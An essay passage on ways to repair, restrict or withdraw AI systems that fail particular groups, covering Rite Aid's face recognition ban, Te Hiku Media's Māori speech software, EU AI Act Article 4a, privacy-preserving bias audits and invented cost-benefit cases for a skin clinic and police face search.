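Adding up harms and benefits can be stricter than objecting to the use of people as a means, though people often assume the reverse. The assumption holds for the moderators, because their suffering is small compared with the benefit to millions of users. But if all 38 people in the transition videos had understood the research and agreed to it, an objection based only on how researchers used them would no longer apply. Someone who added up the harm to every other trans person could still conclude that the researchers should not have built the dataset.

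## Which repairs avoid enlarging the harm, and how should one choose?

Developers can usually repair a failing system in several ways, some of which place little or no further burden on the people it fails. People who disagree about whether a burden is justified may still agree on a repair that imposes less of it.

### Thresholds, reviewers, sensors and synthetic data

Often the easiest repair is to require a higher score before the system acts. UK police briefly did this with their face search in 2024, but gave it up because it produced fewer leads. A higher threshold suits systems whose false alarms do more damage than their misses, which is rarely true of a cancer detector.

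A system can also act only on clear scores and refer uncertain cases to a person. It will probably refer a larger share of the group it predicts least accurately. If a bank's software refers 5% of all applicants but 20% of those without a credit history, more of that group will wait longer for an answer, though a reviewer may catch a mistake. The bank also has to pay reviewers, and referral achieves nothing if they simply trust the software.

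From 2012 to 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition to alert staff to suspected shoplifters. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator, employees acting on false alerts followed customers around shops, searched them, called the police and accused them in front of their families. The FTC said the company had not adequately trained staff or told them that the software could raise false alarms. Rite Aid later required employees to report bad matches, but did nothing to make sure they complied.

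A better sensor removes the error at its source. The Philips oximeter sensor that the FDA cleared in July 2026 does this, if the company's figures hold up in hospitals. But hospitals have to buy the new sensors, and manufacturers still need some dark-skinned volunteers to show that the sensors work.

Synthetic data can replace some of the data people would otherwise contribute. Te Hiku Media, a Māori radio station in New Zealand, built software that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language. The software tended to lose text when the speaker changed. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) describes how the station's team joined existing recordings of different speakers end to end, which gave the software more examples of speaker changes without anyone having to record more speech. The next version mostly fixed the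 problem but made new mistakes, which the team found only because people who knew the language read the transcripts.

### Measuring errors without knowing who is in the group

A company can find out whether its product fails a group without learning which users belong to it, for example by letting an outside organisation hold the labels. Airbnb did this to check whether its hosts turned away Black guests more often. An outside firm guessed guests' race from their photographs and first names, and Airbnb did not receive labels tied to identifiable people. In 2022 Airbnb reported that guests perceived as Black had succeeded in 91.4% of their booking attempts, compared with 94.1% for guests perceived as white. The audit examined hosts' decisions, but the same arrangement would work for software. Its main drawback is that an outside organisation guesses people's race, and users have to trust it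 to keep the guesses safe.

Encryption can reduce the need for trust. Suppose a company wants to know how often its software makes mistakes about gay users:

1. Each user answers a question about their sexuality on their own phone, which records 1 for gay and 0 for straight.
2. The phone splits the answer into two random-looking numbers that add up to it. A 1 might become 5,318 and −5,317.
3. It sends one number to one charity and the other number to a second charity.
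4. The company tells both charities which users its software got wrong.
5. Each charity adds up its numbers for those users and publishes the total.

The two totals add up to the number of gay users whom the software got wrong. Repeating the last step for all users gives the number of gay users, and dividing one by the other gives the error rate. Neither charity can tell from its own numbers who is gay. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, like a clock, so that a single number gives nothing away.)

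Cryptographers call this secure multi-party computation. Employers in Boston have used it since the mid-2010s to measure pay gaps by sex and race without showing one another their payrolls. It protects people only while the two charities refuse to pool their numbers and refuse requests about very small sets of users, because a total for one person would reveal that person's answer. It also can't make people answer honestly, or at all.

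These methods help a company find a gap. If the cause turns out to be missing data, the company still has to get some.

### Recordings that the speakers' community controls

When more data is necessary, the people it comes from can keep control of it. Te Hiku Media, a station owned by five tribes in the far north of New Zealand, has archived its broadcasts since 1990. Leoni and colleagues, who work there, report that the word error rate of its transcription software (roughly the share of words it gets wrong) fell from 27% to 10% as its training data grew from about 400 hours to 5,000. The station also moved to a newer type of model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the extra data alone.

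The station controlled the data and also decided when to release the software. In its region, native speakers pronounce "wh" as "h". They say "hakarongo" for *whakarongo* (to listen), but spell it with "wh". One new version of the software had a lower average error rate than its predecessor but no longer reliably spelled this sound as "wh". It turned *whakamua* (forward) into "haka mua", which is gibberish. The station's language specialists refused to release it. The same version sometimes confused two tense markers, *ko* and *kua*, but the specialists would have accepted that error because either word was grammatical.

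The team suspected the cause was 930 hours of English recordings it had added, in which the sound "h" is nearly always spelled "h". It then added about 90 hours of recordings contributed by people around the country and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switches between languages. This fixed the spelling and lowered the average error rate further. A developer who checked only the average error rate would have released the faulty version, which garbled the speech of the people the station was answerable to.

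The station can also restrict what others do with its tools. According to Kukutai (2024), the licence for its programming interface forbids surveillance, tracking and the building of Māori language datasets. The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future* reports that people who contribute recordings keep ownership of them. Unlike consent and fair pay, a licence like this can lower the exposure harm, s, because the software's owner can refuse to supply the finished product to a police force or an advertiser.

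But a licence restricts only those who need it. OpenAI trained its speech recognition model Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, and Chandran (2023), in *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages*, reports that 1,381 of those hours were in te reo Māori. Four of the station's staff responded with the essay *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023). Anyone Te Hiku turned down could use Whisper instead, though perhaps with worse results.

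Community control is also expensive. The New Zealand government is funding the station's language project for seven years from 2020, according to RNZ, and language specialists have to check recordings before they are used to train the software. Smaller projects may cost much less. Telkom University's *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) describes a synthetic Māori voice that two researchers built from under eight hours of good recordings, although the usual advice is to use hundreds. Speech recognition will probably need more recordings, because recognizing everyone's speech is harder than producing one voice.

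Google's speech recognition was around 1.6 times worse for Black users than for white users, according to a finding cited in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023). To narrow the gap using existing recordings, the researchers trained a classifier to recognise African American English, then used it with rough location data to choose recordings for training. Nobody had to record anything new, but sorting recordings by dialect comes close to sorting people by race.

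Researchers at Howard University found that existing recordings also contain little natural African American English, because many Black users have learned to change how they talk when speaking to a device. The researchers therefore held public events in several cities, where panels of local Black residents took questions about AI and privacy. They then invited people to take part in three weeks of recording. The project collected 600 hours of speech from 32 states.

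Howard owns the recordings and decides who else may use them. At first it is sharing them only with researchers at historically Black colleges and universities, but Google, its partner in the project, may also use them to improve its own products. Google's access makes it more likely that Black users will get speech recognition that works for them, but it gives Howard less power over Google than over anyone else. Such arrangements are still rare. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of research on speech recognition for this dialect, concludes that community consent and shared governance "remain underdeveloped".

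### Five years without face recognition

Withdrawing a system requires nothing more from the people it fails. In December 2023 the FTC announced a settlement that barred Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops or online for five years. The company neither admitted nor denied the FTC's allegations.

The FTC alleged that the software had produced thousands of false matches, and that these were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy or asked its suppliers whether they had. More accurate software would have reduced the false accusations but not the unequal surveillance. EPIC, a US privacy organisation, points out in *FTC Targets Rite Aid's Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* that the company had used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white people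 were not the largest group.

The FTC's *Decision and Order* went beyond switching the cameras off by giving Rite Aid 45 days to delete the customer photographs and videos the system had used, along with any models or algorithms derived from them. Deletion stops a company from continuing to benefit from data it should not have collected and makes it harder to restart the system.

Before using face recognition after the ban, the order would also require Rite Aid to test the system under realistic conditions, on people who had expressly consented, and to measure differences in error between groups. The company would also have to consider whether customers could avoid the system and still use the shop. It would have to stop using the system if it lacked good scientific evidence that the system was accurate, or if it could not promptly remove a risk of serious harm.

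Rite Aid closed its last 89 shops in autumn 2025, according to *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business* (Bacon, 2025), so nobody will find out how well these conditions work there. The cost of the ban is also unknown. The FTC says the company had stopped using the system in 2020, so the ban only prevented its return. A shop that gives up face recognition may catch fewer thieves, and customers may pay for some of the losses.

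### What the law in Europe permits

European data protection law largely forbids companies from processing special categories of data, which include race, health, religion and sexual orientation. This makes it difficult to check whether an AI system treats people differently on these grounds. Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act therefore allowed providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, lending and policing, to process such data to detect and correct bias if they met certain conditions.

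Article 10(5) was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it six days earlier. The Omnibus replaced it with Article 4a, which keeps the conditions but extends the permission to providers of other AI systems and models, and to *deployers*, the organisations that put a system to use. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the final agreement restored the requirement that the processing be strictly necessary.

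The EU AI Act's *Article 4a* sets six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data by technical means and protects it with measures such as replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people can see the data, and the organisation documents their access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
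- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

The rules apply from different dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Permission to use sensitive data against bias (Article 4a) | 27 July 2026 |
| Duty to look for and correct bias in high-risk systems for uses such as hiring, lending and policing | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duty for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

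In December 2026, a company in the EU is allowed to use sensitive data to look for bias, but the AI Act doesn't yet require it to look. Article 4a says explicitly that it creates no such duty for systems that are not high-risk. Age and sex are not special categories of data, so a company comparing errors between men and women only has to follow the ordinary data protection rules.

The condition that no other party may see the data protects people from leaks, but it also seems to prevent a company from giving the labels to an outside auditor. An auditor could still collect answers directly from users who explicitly consent, as in the example with the two charities.

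Most of the conditions limit the harm done in making a repair. None of them covers whether the system should exist, or how many more people it will be used on once it works. The AI Act deals with purpose separately, by banning some uses. Since 2 December 2026 the bans have covered AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child abuse images. A company can't make such a system lawful by making it work equally well on everyone.

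### Six questions to ask in order

A developer or regulator can use these questions to decide whether to repair, restrict or withdraw a system. The order matters because an early answer can remove the need to collect any data.

1. **Would the system's purpose be acceptable if it worked perfectly?** If exposure harms the affected group even without errors, the operator should withdraw the system, limit it to uses that help the group, or justify the harm by its benefits to others.
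2. **Is missing data the cause?** More examples won't fix a poor sensor, a wrong target, biased labels or a badly chosen threshold.
3. **Would another repair ask less of the group?** The developer should try a different threshold, existing data, synthetic examples or a better sensor first, and should choose the least intrusive repair that works well enough.
4. **Will anyone cap the system's use after the repair?** If s is positive, a cap is essential, and someone other than the operator should have to approve any increase. If s is negative, wider use helps, and a cap would do harm.
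5. **Who gains, and can people refuse?** This covers both the people who contribute data and the people on whom the operator later uses the system. Contributors should be likely to benefit or receive fair pay, and nobody should lose food, work or medical care by saying no.
6. **What result would stop the work?** The developer should write this down before starting, because it is easy to find reasons to continue once the money is spent. Te Hiku's specialists had a rule of this kind when they put regional pronunciation ahead of the average error rate.

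### A skin clinic

In this invented case, a chain of clinics uses software to help doctors diagnose skin conditions in 20,000 dark-skinned patients a year. The software is wrong for 10% of them, and each error does 50 units of harm. Apart from its errors, the software benefits each patient by 4 units compared with a doctor working alone, so s is −4.

The clinics could repair the software by asking 2,000 patients for photographs and, where the diagnosis is uncertain, a small skin sample. This would harm each contributor by an average of 3 units, and the developer expects it to lower the error rate to 4%. Or the clinics could restrict the software to the 8,000 patients with common conditions, for whom its error rate is already 5%. The formula from the beginning, N(e·h + s) + R, gives the total harm in the first year. Withdrawal counts as zero because the other options are measured against doctors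 working alone.

| Option | Patients | Error rate | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the software as it is | 20,000 | 10% | 20,000 |
| Repair | 20,000 | 4% | −34,000 |
| Restrict to common conditions | 8,000 | 5% | −12,000 |
| Withdraw | 0 | – | 0 |

The repair looks best only if it works as well as the developer expects. If the error rate falls only to 6.2%, the repair does no better than the restriction, and at 7.4% it does no better than withdrawal. The repair cost matters much less, since it could more than quadruple and the repair would still be the best option.

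The clinics should therefore measure the error rate after the repair. Using the sample-size formula from the lending trial, estimating a 4% error rate to within 2.2 percentage points requires about 305 patients with confirmed diagnoses. The clinics can restrict the software immediately, collect the photographs in stages, and stop if the error rate levels off above 6.2%. They don't need a cap, because each additional patient benefits on average.

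### A police face search

In another invented case, police run 10,000 face searches a year for suspects from a minority group, 2,000 over serious violence and 8,000 over minor offences. The software produces a false match in 5% of searches, and each false match does 40 units of harm to someone in the group. Apart from false matches, each search over serious violence benefits the group by 6 units, because many of the victims belong to it. Nobody knows whether a search over a minor offence helps the group by catching thieves or harms it through needless arrests, so the table shows both possibilities.

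A new algorithm would cut false matches to 1% of searches, and testing it on volunteers would cause 1,000 units of harm. Without a cap, police would run 28,000 searches a year for minor offences instead of 8,000.

| Option | Total harm if each minor search otherwise harms the group by 1 | Total harm if each minor search otherwise helps the group by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the search as it is | 16,000 | 0 |
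| Repair, no cap | 29,000 | −27,000 |
| Repair, capped at 10,000 searches | 1,000 | −15,000 |
| Restrict the old software to serious violence | −8,000 | −8,000 |
| Repair and restrict to serious violence | −10,200 | −10,200 |
| Withdraw | 0 | 0 |

Repairing the software without limiting its use is either the best option or the worst, depending on whether searches over minor offences help the group. To find out, someone would have to follow up a sample of correct matches and learn what the suspects had done, to whom, and what happened to them, which another accuracy test wouldn't show. Until then, police could repair the software and use it only for serious violence, which leaves the group better off whether or not searches over minor offences help it.

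This conclusion depends on the assumed benefit of 6 units. If searches over serious violence helped the group by less than 0.9 units each, withdrawal would be better than even the repaired and restricted search. Someone who shares Hassein's view of the police would put the benefit below that, and so would answer the question about purpose differently. The disagreement is about how much these searches help the group, which the table can't settle.

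Police should also ask whether a smaller repair would be enough. They could raise the threshold on the old software immediately, without testing anyone. People in the custody database can't refuse to be searched, which is another reason for a limit that someone outside the police controls.

### Can anyone trust the numbers?

Critics can object that a wrongful arrest, a missed cancer and a leaked photograph have no common unit. They are partly right, and the numbers in both cases are invented. But a decision often needs only a rough comparison between two things. After the repair, 1% of police searches produce a false match, which does 40 units of harm, so the average harm is 0.4 units per search. Extending the search to minor offences is therefore worthwhile for the group only if 100 such searches do more good than one false match does harm. Residents can debate that without mentioning units,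 although they may not agree.

Developers should not weigh deception or coercion against a repair's benefits. They can first rule out repairs that involve either, then compare the harms and benefits of the remaining options.

Developers may choose estimates that suit them. Rite Aid didn't measure its false matches, and UK police chiefs knew about the bias in their software for more than a year before the data protection regulator did. The best protection is to identify the number the decision depends on and have somebody else measure it. An outside hospital can do this fairly easily for the skin clinic by checking the diagnoses of 305 patients. Outside measurement is harder for the police search because only the police have records of what happened after each match.

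Current rules don't go that far. The FTC's order would have let Rite Aid assess its own face recognition and report the results to its own board, though it required outside assessors for the company's information security. Under Article 4a, the organisation that wants the sensitive data also writes its own explanation of why the data is needed. Te Hiku's specialists rejected their own station's software, but they had reason to be strict because their community would use it.

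Caps on a system's use also erode. Suppose police repair the search and restrict it to serious violence, but the restriction may collapse and leave the repaired search uncapped. If searches over minor offences harm the group, the total harm is −10,200 while the restriction holds and 29,000 if it collapses. The repair is then better than withdrawal only if the chance of collapse is below about 26%. A regulator who thinks the chance is higher should refuse the repair, even though it would help the group if the restriction held.

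The few examples suggest that a limit lasts longer when the police cannot lift it themselves. UK police chiefs reversed their own higher threshold within a month. The ban in New Orleans, which only the city council could change, lasted about a year and a half before the council weakened it. Two cases are not much evidence, and the second shows that withdrawing a system may not last either. Deleting the models, as the FTC ordered, makes a return slower and more expensive, but a police force or shop chain with enough money can still buy another system.
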